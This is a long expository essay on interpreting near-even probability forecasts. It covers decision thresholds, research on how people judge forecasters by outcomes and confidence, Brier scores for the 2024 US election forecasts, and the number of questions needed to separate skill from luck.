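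If the four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% deserve equal weight, the chance is their average, 69%. If the lowest estimate was 30% instead, the average is still 66%. Equal weights are only a starting point, because some estimates deserved more trust than others. The lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to attack the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount it. The team leader may have been too attached to his own operation. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons nine years earlier, which had made him wary of partial evidence, perhaps too wary. None of these adjustments leads naturally to 50%. In a radio interview that WUSF (2014) carried, Friedman said that by treating the odds as a coin flip, Obama implicitly gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

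Averaging estimates works only if the analysts have all seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Their combined estimate should be above 40%, because each has a clue the other lacks. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives about 84%.

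Obama had reasons for caution. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* recalls the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran, which may have kept Jimmy Carter from winning a second term. But the consequences of failure should affect how high a probability Obama required before acting, not the estimate itself, which should reflect only the facts. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that caution would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that bin Laden has been found, but raise her estimate of the chance that terrorists are about to attack.

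A raid is a gamble, so its threshold takes a slightly different form. If the gain from success is G and the loss from failure is F, the raid is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds F ÷ (F + G). Suppose for simplicity that the raid succeeds whenever bin Laden is there, and that G is 100. If the loss from raiding the wrong house is 60, the threshold is 37.5%, and the raid is worth ordering at either 50% or 69%. If the loss is 150, the threshold is 60%. Someone who believes the chance is 50% would then call off the raid, although at 69% it would be worth 22.5 on average.

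Obama ordered the raid while calling it an even bet. If he was acting on those odds, his threshold was no higher than 50%, and an estimate of 69% would have led to the same order. The 50-50 estimate was therefore good enough for his decision to raid, though it would have been a poor guide for a more cautious president. Obama also had to decide whether to wait, which risked alerting bin Laden and made sense only if more intelligence was likely to change the estimate. The 50-50 figure left out that likelihood, which was what he most needed to know for this choice. A range from 30% to 95% could mean either that decisive evidence was on its way or that the analysts had exhausted every source and still disagreed.

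Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the raid's success does not show that the process was sound, because bad decisions sometimes end well.

### Salting roads

Nobody can check Obama's choice against a known threshold, but experimenters can set the costs and so know the threshold. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleague Jared LeClerc did this with a game in which lay participants maintain roads in winter. On each trial, players either pay for salt from a limited budget or save the money and risk a severe penalty if the roads freeze. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, describes these experiments and adds three of her own. The researchers set a low threshold for salting because dangerous weather often justifies precautions even when it is unlikely. A player who salted only when freezing was more likely than not would lose money.

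Players' most common mistake was failing to salt when the chance of freezing was high enough to justify it. Those who saw the probability made better decisions than those who saw only a single-value forecast, and the benefit grew as forecasts became less accurate. That is encouraging for near-even forecasts, which are most common when the weather is hard to predict. Adding advice to a single-value forecast did not improve decisions, but players who got advice with a probability made fewer mistakes. In Grounds's own experiments, people who were better with numbers made better decisions, but no group did substantially worse because they saw a probability.

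The threshold for salting was low enough that a good player would salt at both 45% and 55%. These experiments therefore test whether people will act at less than even odds, not whether they can tell those two forecasts apart.

The wording of a forecast can also affect the decision. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Being the Decider* describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which some people read that there was a 90% chance the roads would freeze and others that there was a 10% chance they would not. The first group was much more likely to salt the roads. The effect may be smaller when the two numbers are 55% and 45%, because they are closer together. But they fall on opposite sides of 50%, so a reader who acts only on what is "likely" would salt after one wording but not the other.

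Reluctance to act on modest odds may also contribute to low evacuation rates. Grounds reports that only 42% of interviewed residents under mandatory evacuation orders left for hurricanes Andrew and Hugo, and that 70% of people surveyed in a Hurricane Sandy evacuation zone stayed. She suggests that people stay because they doubt the disaster will happen. Leaving is also expensive and disruptive, so the figures don't show how many stayed because they misjudged the odds.

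People turn down unlikely gains even when trying is free. Marginal Revolution's *Is there a neglect of low-probability gains?* (2022) quotes the summary of seven experiments in which 2,890 adults often rejected free gambles such as a 1% chance of $99. The threshold for accepting a free gamble is zero, so any chance of winning is worth taking. The participants also rejected low-probability gambles more often than high-probability ones with the same average payout, so they were responding to the probability itself.

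One explanation, from Lewis and Simmons (2020), is that people prefer decisions they expect to feel good about afterwards, and feel best about decisions followed by success, whether or not the decision caused it. In nine experiments, Lewis and Simmons found that people would pay more to raise a chance of success that was already high, for instance from 80% to 90%, than to raise a low one, for instance from 10% to 20%. Each increase is worth the same on average, a tenth of the prize, and so is an increase from 45% to 55%. People who avoid probable failure will pay too little for that last increase.

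### The likeliest outcome at less than 50%

When there are three or more possible outcomes, the most likely one may have a chance below 50%. If an outcome has a 20% chance and every other outcome has less, people know that it is the most likely, but they predict it less often than they would if its chance were high. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025) call this the low absolute likelihood effect in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*. The result feels hard to predict, so people follow a gut feeling or choose at random.

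This is a mistake if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Suppose three parties have chances of 45%, 30% and 25% of winning an election. Predicting that the first party will win gives a 45% chance of being right, compared with 33% for picking a party at random and about 36% for picking each party in proportion to its chances. Sun (2024) points out in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making* that the best prediction depends only on which probability is highest, not on how high it is.

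Sun and LeBoeuf found that people made the mistake less often when their attention was drawn to how the outcomes compared, or when they were advising someone else. So a person unsure about a 45% favourite might ask what she would tell a friend. People don't always make the mistake. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found that people given a frequency distribution did tend to predict the most likely values, but overestimated how likely those values were.

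Breaking a probability into small parts can also make it look smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) gives the example of a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Readers who also learn that 10% of people catch it from one kind of flea, 8% from another and so on judge the infection less likely than readers who see only the total. Karmarkar and Kupor had earlier found the effect in 13 experiments.

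Deciding how to act takes more than predicting the most likely outcome. If a party with a 25% chance of winning would tax a firm heavily, the firm may need to prepare for that party to win even though it expects a different result.

### Officials and lay people

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and people who weigh such odds for a living may do better. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 lay people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations, including a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some saw probabilities as numbers and others as words such as "likely". They rated their support for the operation, and for waiting for more information, on a scale of 1 to 7.

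The researchers tested a common worry that numbers look scientific and make officials overconfident, and found the opposite. Across all the scenarios, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points among lay people and by 0.10 among 208 officials, though the drop among officials could be chance. In the middle version of the hostage rescue, however, support fell almost equally, by 0.92 among officials and 0.98 among lay people. In a second group of 199 officials, who saw only that version, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

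In that version, analysts thought there was a 65% chance that the hostages were at the site and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplied together, those give a 52% chance of success, though the text did not describe the mission as a near-even gamble. Someone who read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that a rescue was then "very likely" to work could easily miss how close the mission was to a coin flip. The researchers did not establish why numbers made people more cautious. The experiment had no correct answer, and with three lives at stake a 52% chance may have been worth taking, so the caution was not necessarily an improvement.

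Officials do better than lay people in some respects when they estimate probabilities themselves. In the second experiment, 98% of officials and 81% of lay people were more accurate than someone guessing at random. But both groups gave more extreme answers in numbers than in words, which made them less accurate. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest performers, and the format made no clear difference among the better half of each group.

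*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports about 63,000 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Nearly all the estimates were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials called 90% likely were true 57% of the time. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. They were about as overconfident as 775 lay people who took one of the same surveys.

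Most officials would have done better to answer "I don't know," though that would not have been useful. Friedman's officials could at least tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their estimates were too far from 50%. A two-minute briefing on earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, mostly by making people more cautious.

Friedman also found a bias that matters particularly for near-even forecasts. He randomly assigned officials to estimate either the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 or the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to at most 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official who has no idea which is true may therefore answer 55% to either version, and a 55% that comes from the wording contains no information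 about the world. Asking both versions and comparing the answers would reveal the bias.

This evidence suggests that officials know more than lay people but are about as overconfident, and that numbers affect both groups in much the same way. None of these experiments gave officials a fixed cost and loss, so it is unclear whether they would act on a 55% chance more sensibly than the public.

### Choosing yes or no

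A busy official might object that a precise forecast still leads to a yes-or-no decision. The helicopters either take off or stay on the ground, so an adviser could save time by rounding 55% to "he's there."

The decision has to be yes or no, but an adviser can't round the forecast correctly without knowing the probability at which a person should act, which varies from person to person. A grower with cheap covers should act on a 45% chance of frost, while her neighbour with expensive ones should not, so either "frost expected" or "no frost expected" would mislead one of them. One reason Grounds gives for publishing numbers is that people who tolerate different amounts of risk can use the same forecast.

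A forecast near 50% is not in itself a reason to take a half-measure. If covering the whole crop costs 10 and a frost would cost 100, covering half of it at a 45% forecast costs 5 for the covers and an average of 22.5 in frost damage. The total is 27.5, compared with 10 for covering everything. A half-measure limits the worst case, which may be worth paying for, but under the simple rule its average cost always lies between those of the two full choices.

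The official is right about decisions close to the threshold. If covers cost half the value of the crop, a grower does equally well on average with or without them at a 50% chance of frost, and the wrong choice at 55% loses her little. She shouldn't spend long deciding unless a better forecast is due before the frost.

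## Judging a forecaster after the event

If a forecaster gives a 55% chance of frost and the night stays mild, the grower may decide that he was wrong and listen to someone else next time. This is winner-picking, which means grading a forecaster by whether the outcome he favoured occurred, whatever probability he gave it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner called it the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. Alex Brogan's 2022 newsletter *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* gives the example of people who call a 70% forecast of rain right if it rains and wrong if it doesn't.

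A 55% forecast allows for both outcomes, so neither outcome can show that it was right or wrong. The outcome does affect the forecaster's Brier score, though, and the table compares those scores with grades based on whether the forecaster favored the outcome that occurred.

| Chance given to A | Brier score if A wins | Winner-picking grade | Brier score if A loses | Winner-picking grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
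| 45% | 0.3025 | wrong | 0.2025 | right |
| 49% | 0.2601 | wrong | 0.2401 | right |
| 51% | 0.2401 | right | 0.2601 | wrong |
| 55% | 0.2025 | right | 0.3025 | wrong |
| 95% | 0.0025 | right | 0.9025 | wrong |

If forecasters are judged by whether they picked the winner, one who gave A 49% and one who gave A 51% get opposite grades, although their Brier scores differ by only 0.02. This method also ignores much larger differences between forecasts on the same side of 50%. If A loses, forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as wrong, although the Brier score for the 95% forecast is about three times as bad.

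Judging forecasters only by whether their favorite won gives them no reason to be honest about a close contest. If A has a 55% chance of winning, a forecaster who announces 55%, 75% or 100% will be counted right equally often. Exaggerating doesn't hurt her record, and she may gain from it if people admire confidence.

When two forecasters are on opposite sides of 50%, winner-picking agrees with the Brier score, because the forecaster on the side of the actual outcome always has the better score. If A wins, it is reasonable to think slightly better of the forecaster who gave A 55% than of the one who gave 45%, but it is a mistake to think much better of her, because one outcome is very little evidence of skill.

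### Naming the winner or coming close

Forecasting experts generally judge a predicted amount by how close it came to the result. In fifteen studies published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2025, Jay Naborn and Jonathan Bogard found that lay people usually prefer a forecaster who named the winner to one who came closer on the margin. They call this habit the "pick-the-winner-picker heuristic".

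In an election study, 164 people recruited on Mechanical Turk read about two pundits. One had predicted that Smith would win by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3, so the first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by 4, but participants rated the first more highly. Their average preference was 0.58 standard deviations from indifference (the effect size, *d*). If preferences were normally distributed, about 72% of participants favoured the first pundit.

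Another study, with 443 people, tested whether the preference for forecasters who name the winner depends on how much winning matters. One basketball fan predicted that the Wildcats would lead by 10 points, and another that the Bulldogs would lead by 3. The Wildcats led by 2, so the first fan had named the right team but the second had come closer. Some participants read that the predictions and scores were for the end of the game, and others that they were for half-time, when being ahead doesn't decide the game. The half-time group's preference for the first fan was clearly weaker. Naborn and Bogard conclude that people give separate weights to naming the winner and to coming close, and that the weights depend on which matters more in the situation.

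Naborn and Bogard also tested a case in which luck decided the winner. Participants read about an election between Winters and Lester. Two weeks before the vote, there was a 60% chance of rain on election day where most of Winters's supporters lived, and rain would keep many of them at home. One forecaster predicted that Winters would win by 9 points, and the other that Lester would win by 1. It stayed dry, and Winters won by 2. Participants still preferred the forecaster who had picked Winters, and Naborn and Bogard argue that participants were rewarding luck.

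A worked example supports their reading. Suppose rain would have cost Winters 5 points. He would then have won by 2 on a dry day and lost by 3 on a wet one. With a 60% chance of rain, the average result is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1

or a 1-point win for Lester, which is what the less popular forecaster predicted. On these assumptions he made the best possible forecast, and the weather made him look wrong.

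One critic objected that participants did not know whether either forecaster had taken the rain into account. A participant could reasonably suppose that the forecaster who named Winters had judged that it would stay dry, or that Winters's supporters would turn out anyway, and credit the forecaster with skill. The objection is fair and weakens the claim that skill could have played no part, but it does little to defend the forecast itself. Winters won by only 2 points on the kind of day that suited him best, so a forecast of a 9-point win was too high whatever the forecaster had assumed about the weather.

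### The case for caring about the winner

People have good reason to care who wins. A candidate who wins by one vote still takes office, and a firm that prepared for the other candidate may lose money however close the forecast was. The same critic complains that social scientists are too quick to call a way of thinking a bias. Naborn and Bogard describe their participants as giving more weight to whatever matters more in the situation, which sounds sensible. The researchers accept that the habit might be a good strategy for someone who cares only about the winner.

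Naborn and Bogard argue that the most important part of a result is not necessarily the best guide to a forecaster's skill. A voter choosing whom to trust at the next election wants the forecaster most likely to name the next winner, who may not be the one who named the last winner. Naborn and Bogard tested this with a simulated tournament, using professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the winner of the next game than forecasters who had come closer on the margin.

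The difference is small, so a football fan loses little by following whichever forecaster picked last week's winner. Still, it is evidence against that habit, even for a fan who only wants to pick winners. This is probably because a close game could easily have gone the other way, while the size of a forecaster's miss still tells us something about how well he understood the teams.

Naborn and Bogard also report that experts had a weaker preference than lay people for forecasters who had named the winner, and take this as further evidence that lay people are making a mistake. This is less convincing than the football simulation, since experts may have learned a different convention.

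Professional forecasters also sometimes count how often they were on the right side of 50%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team Tetlock helped to lead, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran on more than 200 questions about world events. The official measure was the Brier score, but *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) also reports that the team's best method of combining forecasts put 86.2% of all daily forecasts on the right side of 50%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that individual forecasters were on the correct side on 75% of days on average, compared with 47% expected by chance.

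Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is easy to understand, and over hundreds of questions the count does reflect skill. But it treats a forecast of 51% like one of 99%, and moving from 49% to 51% flips the forecaster's grade for that day between right and wrong. Even a perfect forecaster would score low on close questions. If they all had a 55% chance, she would be on the right side only 55% of the time.

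### From margins to chances

Naborn and Bogard's main experiments used margin forecasts, such as a win by 9 points. People plausibly treat a 55% chance and a 45% chance the same way, but this is an inference.

This inference needs care because margin forecasts and probability forecasts give a grader different evidence. Suppose both pundits in the election study had errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the earlier formula, predicting Smith by 9 implied a 99% chance that Smith would win, and predicting Jones by 1 implied a 40% chance. When Smith won, the pundits' Brier scores would have been about 0.0001 and 0.36, so the one who was closer on the margin would have scored far worse on the probability.

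So a grader who looks only at chances would prefer the same pundit that the participants did. The participants may have gone wrong by ignoring the margin, which they could see. Someone comparing a 55% forecast with a 45% forecast has no margin to ignore, so any mistake will come from treating a small difference in score as the difference between a good forecaster and a bad one. None of the Naborn and Bogard experiments described here measures how often people do that.

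### The event a forecaster names

*Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) reports seven experiments on how people judge forecasts with the same meaning but different wording. In one, 112 Americans recruited online read about a student's forecast for a football game between universities A and B. Some read that the student gave B a 30% chance of winning, and others that the student gave A a 70% chance. B won in both cases.

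"70% for A" and "30% for B" are the same forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.49 after B happened. Yet 52% of people who read "70% for A" called the prediction wrong, compared with 21% of those who read "30% for B". The two groups' average accuracy ratings on a nine-point scale were 3.3 and 4.9, respectively.

This differs from winner-picking. Both wordings make A the favourite, so someone who graded by the favoured outcome would call both wrong. Yeung's participants seem instead to have checked whether the event the forecaster named had happened. He suggests they remembered only the gist, "some chance that B will win", and found that it fitted the result.

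The effect also appeared when people were asked whether the forecast was right. Among 78 other people, 55% called the "30% for B" forecast right, compared with 21% for the "70% for A" forecast. Students in Beijing who read about a basketball game also rated the forecast that named the winner as more accurate, by 5.6 to 4.0. The shares who called the forecasts wrong, 16% and 32%, did not differ enough to rule out chance. That sample was small because 62 of the 137 students failed a check that they had read the instructions.

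In another experiment, 124 people used a seven-point scale to rate a forecast about a student council vote. The table gives each group's average ratings for the first result it saw.

| Wording of the forecast | Rating if the proposal passed | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that it will pass | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| 30% chance that it will fail | 3.79 | 3.74 |

People who read that the proposal had a 70% chance of passing gave accuracy ratings that depended strongly on the result. People who read that it had a 30% chance of failing rated the forecast about equally accurate either way, although its squared error is 0.09 if the proposal passes and 0.49 if it fails.

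These ratings give forecasters a reason to name the more likely event. If the proposal has a 70% chance of passing, the average rating would be about 5.0 for the first wording and 3.8 for the second. But when the less likely event occurs, a forecaster looks better if she happened to name it.

People can even prefer the worse forecast for this reason. Yeung asked 85 people to compare two investment analysts. One had given a company an 80% chance of going public within a year, and the other had given it a 15% chance of not going public, which means an 85% chance of doing so. The company stayed private. The second analyst had the worse Brier score, 0.72 against 0.64, but 66% of participants thought he had made the better predictions.

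People who chose the better analyst were also better with numbers, answering an average of 5.4 of 8 test questions correctly, compared with 4.4 for the others. The order of the forecasts mattered too, so the preference for the worse analyst is less stable than the 66% suggests. When he came first, 35 of 44 people chose him, but when he came second, people split almost equally.

Pointing out that the two wordings mean the same thing helped only a little. In Yeung's last experiment, 115 people rated a forecast, saw it in the other wording and then rated it again. About 74% agreed that the two were logically the same, but 58% kept their original rating. The gap between the groups' ratings shrank from 1.2 points to 0.7 on a seven-point scale.

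A speaker's choice of words can carry information, so a listener might have reason to treat equivalent forecasts differently. Someone who says "B has a 30% chance" may be hinting that people underrate B. Yeung accepts this, but still thinks it is a problem when people rate two forecasts differently for accuracy while agreeing that they are equivalent.

Yeung's forecasts all gave the favourite between 70% and 85%, so they don't show what happens at 55%. The effect may well occur there too, since it depends on which event the forecaster names, not on whether its probability is above 50%. If so, graders would judge "A has a 55% chance" and "B has a 45% chance" differently when B wins. A grader can avoid the problem by writing down both probabilities before the event, 55% for A and 45% for B, and scoring the pair.

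### Forecasts that should miss half the time

One experiment tested a forecast of exactly 50%, though for a range. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a river flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that the water would reach between 4 and 7 km from the river. Geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would reach between 2 and 9 km. Depending on the version participants read, the flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was always outside A's range and within or at the edge of B's.

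On a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 7 ("completely correct"), participants rated B 6.06 and A 3.17 on average. Yet the two geologists had made almost the same forecast. If the possible distances follow a normal distribution around 5.5 km, A's range implies a standard deviation of 2.2 km and B's implies 2.1 km. A had reported the middle half of the distribution, so the actual distance should fall outside A's range half the time.

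Participants noticed the probabilities, and 87% said that B was more certain. In an earlier experiment that gave the ranges without probabilities, 88% thought the expert with the narrow range was more certain. Participants who saw the probabilities used them to judge how sure each geologist was, but hardly used them to decide who had been right. They marked A down less for a near miss than for a far one, so their grading was not completely all-or-nothing.

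People also distinguish sharply between right and wrong in other kinds of judgement. *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, a release from the operations research society INFORMS, describes 16 studies by the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst. People cared a great deal about the difference between exactly right and slightly wrong, but much less about how wrong a prediction was beyond that. When they made predictions themselves from a probability distribution, they tended to choose the value most likely to be exactly right, even though this made their errors larger when they missed.

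A near-even forecast can lose as much credit as a confident one, perhaps because graders sort forecasts into right and wrong. Once a grader has judged a 55% forecast wrong, it matters little to her that a 95% forecast would have been much worse.

People are more forgiving of a forecast when the question offers an answer other than "wrong". In the 2020 survey described earlier, YouGov asked people in Britain about a sports analytics firm that had forecast a tennis match. Asked what they would think if a player with a 49% chance won, 42% said that the model was correct and an unlikely outcome had happened, while 21% said that the model was incorrect.

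| Winner's forecast chance | Would call the model correct | Would call it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 21% |
| 29% | about 29% | 34% |
| 1% | 18% | 49% |

Among people with an opinion, two thirds accepted the 49% forecast after the other player won, which suggests that not everyone judges a forecast by who won. But a fifth of all respondents rejected it, even though it had called the match almost a coin toss. Many others had no opinion, and about 37% of answers across the questions were "don't know", nearly twice YouGov's usual rate for current affairs.

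The wording probably affected these answers. To call the model correct, people also had to call a 49% outcome "unlikely", which might have put some of them off. The question described only one model, with no rival that had favoured the winner. People may be harsher when a rival got it "right", as a rival could in Naborn and Bogard's studies.

YouGov chose 29% because FiveThirtyEight had given Donald Trump that chance of winning in 2016. Many people took his victory as proof that the model had failed, although a 29% chance is slightly higher than the chance of tossing two heads in a row. When YouGov described the tennis forecast as the number of wins in 100 simulated matches, the main effect was more "don't know" answers.

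### Confidence as a sign of skill

People also judge forecasters before the outcome is known, and they can favour whoever sounds more certain. In a study by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Ince, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, people who heard a forecaster give team A a 70% chance of winning rather than a 30% chance thought she was more confident, had done a deeper analysis and deserved more trust. They also expected her forecast to be more accurate.

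Bagchi and Ince argue that people focus on the event named in a forecast and neglect the chance that it won't happen. People therefore read a low chance that A will win as a general lack of confidence, when it is confidence that A will lose. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who gives A a 45% chance may seem less sure than one who gives A 55%, but the effect should be smaller because the numbers are so close.

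*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

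Price and Stone describe a "confidence heuristic", in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is on the right side more often. In their third experiment, the advisers' confidence changed how many correct calls students thought each had made. Confidence can therefore distort the count people use to pick the better forecaster, and a cautious adviser may seem to have missed more than a confident one even if both were on the right side of 50% equally often.

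Later experiments suggest that people don't dislike uncertainty as such, although the heuristic implies that they would judge someone who gives 55% forecasts harshly. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't mark advisers down for giving a numerical probability or a range, or for saying that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice expressed uncertainty.

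Doubt about oneself differs from doubt about the event. "I'm not sure, but I think A will win" sounds like an adviser who hasn't done the work, while "A has a 55% chance of winning" can come from someone who has studied the contest and found it close. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception: people didn't like it when a confident adviser added "probably".

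Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people not only approve of uncertain advice but also act on it. Participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's, which sometimes came with a confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability). In all but one of the studies, they were at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it included the interval, and in some they were significantly more likely to.

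The students in Price and Stone's experiments compared two advisers over several stocks, and one adviser consistently sounded surer than the other. That may make greater confidence look like greater ability. An uncertain forecast of a single event gives people no such comparison to make. People may also accept probabilities in general and still respect a 55% forecast less than an 80% one.

How people judge a forecaster's confidence also depends on who is judging. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers were more expert. The exception was when high scorers had reason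 to think the outcome really was close to certain. The pattern appeared in forecasts about finance, products and sport.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, which can make up for lower average confidence. Variation is a reasonable thing to look for, since someone who gives 55% to every match is no more useful than the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. But varied forecasts can still be badly calibrated, so an adviser's apparent expertise is worth checking against results.

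### The 2024 presidential election

The 2024 election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris was a rare case in which well-known forecasters published near-even probabilities for a closely watched event. On election morning, FiveThirtyEight and Nate Silver, who by then ran a separate model, both gave each candidate about a 50% chance. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd answering *How many electoral votes will Donald Trump win* put 57% on 269 or fewer and 43% on the 270 or more he needed to win outright.

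*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) averaged polls, people's expectations, statistical models and simple rules of thumb to forecast the margin. It predicted that Harris would win 50.8% of the two-party vote and 276 electoral votes to Trump's 262.

Betting markets, by contrast, favoured Trump. Contracts on his victory traded near 62 cents on Polymarket, the largest prediction market. The data scientist Thomas Miller, who turned betting prices into an election forecast, also had Trump ahead, by a modest and changing margin. But he told Fortune (2024) on election day that the prices were slightly biased towards Republicans, because most bettors were men who often bet on sport, and because some people's bets partly reflected who they wanted to win. He had corrected for this bias but was unsure whether he had corrected enough.

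Trump won with 312 electoral votes. The table gives the Brier score for each probability.

| Forecast | Chance of a Trump win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 62% | 0.144 |
| FiveThirtyEight and Silver | about 50% | 0.250 |
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 43% | 0.325 |

(The crowd's 43% leaves out a 269–269 tie, which the House of Representatives would have had to settle.)

Judged by whether they picked the winner, Polymarket was right, the crowd was wrong and the two models were useless. The scores put them in the same order, but the market's advantage over the models is about 0.11, a gap that a single result can easily create or reverse. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored 0.384 and come last.

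Graefe's forecast shows that in a close race, a small error can be enough to name the wrong winner. Harris received 49.19% of the two-party vote, so he overestimated her share by 1.6 points and wrongly predicted that she would win. Someone who had given her 47% would have been off by 2.2 points but named the right winner. A reader who judged forecasters as Naborn and Bogard's participants did would have trusted the second forecaster more.

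Some people did judge forecasters by how close they came to the result. *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* (2024), a notice from East Carolina University, praised its political scientist Brad Lockerbie for giving Harris 49.1%, less than a tenth of a point from the result. His was the closest of the academic forecasts in a leading journal's collection. The notice contrasted him with the historian Allan Lichtman, who had forecast a Harris win.

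Lockerbie passed both tests, since his forecast was close on the vote share and correctly put Harris behind. Lichtman's method names only a winner, so there is less to check than with a forecast that gives a probability or a vote share. The comparison is weak evidence about either man's method, and the university had a reason to pick the standard that made its own professor look good.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* congratulates the market after Trump's victory but maintains that its price for him had been too high. Polymarket's admirers believed the market had foreseen a victory that the models missed. Alexander based his argument on other elections and questions instead of this one. In a comparison of forecasts for the 2022 midterms, every forecaster that didn't use money beat every real-money market. Over a longer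 period, the real-money markets and FiveThirtyEight had done about equally well, with FiveThirtyEight very slightly ahead.

Alexander also pointed out that after Harris had lost, PredictIt, another real-money market, still priced her chance of being the next president at 7%. His commenters wondered whether Joe Biden might resign early so that she could take over. That price suggests something other than careful estimates can move a market, though PredictIt's mistakes are only indirect evidence about Polymarket.

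Le's correction for political prices a week before the result converts 62 cents to a chance of about 71%, which would instead mean that Polymarket was too cautious about Trump. But the correction doesn't account for any bias towards one party, which was Miller's concern. Trump's victory is consistent with a true chance of 50%, 62% or 71%, and is only slight evidence for the higher figures.

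## Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 55% chance, forecaster B gives it 45%, and it happens. A now deserves slightly more trust than B, and the likelihood ratio shows how much more. This is the number of times more probable the outcome was under one forecast than under the other:

0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22

The new odds in A's favour are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who trusted the two equally, at odds of 1 to 1, should now favour A by 1.22 to 1, or 55 to 45. Someone who already trusted A three times as much as B should move from 75% to 79% in A's favour. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 1.22 to 1 in B's favour.

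Before the 2024 US election, Polymarket put Trump's chance of winning at 62% and the models put it at 50%. His win was 1.24 times as probable under the market's forecast, so a person who had trusted the market and the models equally beforehand should have ended up favouring the market by only 55 to 45.

A single outcome can count much more heavily against a forecast far from 50%. If a third forecaster had given the event a 5% chance, its happening would favour A over him by 11 to 1. But it would also favour someone who said 70% over A by 1.27 to 1, even if A's 55% was exactly right. It takes a run of outcomes for her exaggeration to count against her.

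### How many questions it takes

When events are independent, the likelihood ratios comparing two forecasters multiply. Suppose A says 55% and B says 45% about each of 100 events, and 55 of them happen. The 45 failures cancel 45 of the successes, leaving ten factors of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 7.4 to 1 in A's favour. Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right should now be 88% sure that A is. But even if every event really had a 55% chance, there is an 18% probability that 50 or fewer would happen, in which case the record wouldn't favour A.

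The Brier score leads to a similar conclusion, and it works for any mixture of forecasts. If the true chance is always 55%, the steps are:

1. When an event happens, A scores 0.2025 and B scores 0.3025, so A does better by 0.10. When it doesn't, A does worse by 0.10.
2. A's average advantage per question is 0.55 × 0.10 − 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.01.
3. The standard deviation of that advantage is √(0.10² − 0.01²), or about 0.0995, ten times the advantage itself.
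4. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average (the typical size of the luck in it) is 0.0995 ÷ √*n*.
5. A common test asks for a gap of 1.645 standard errors, which two equally good forecasters would produce in A's favour only 5% of the time. The expected gap reaches that size when 0.01 = 1.645 × 0.0995 ÷ √*n*, so *n* is about 270.

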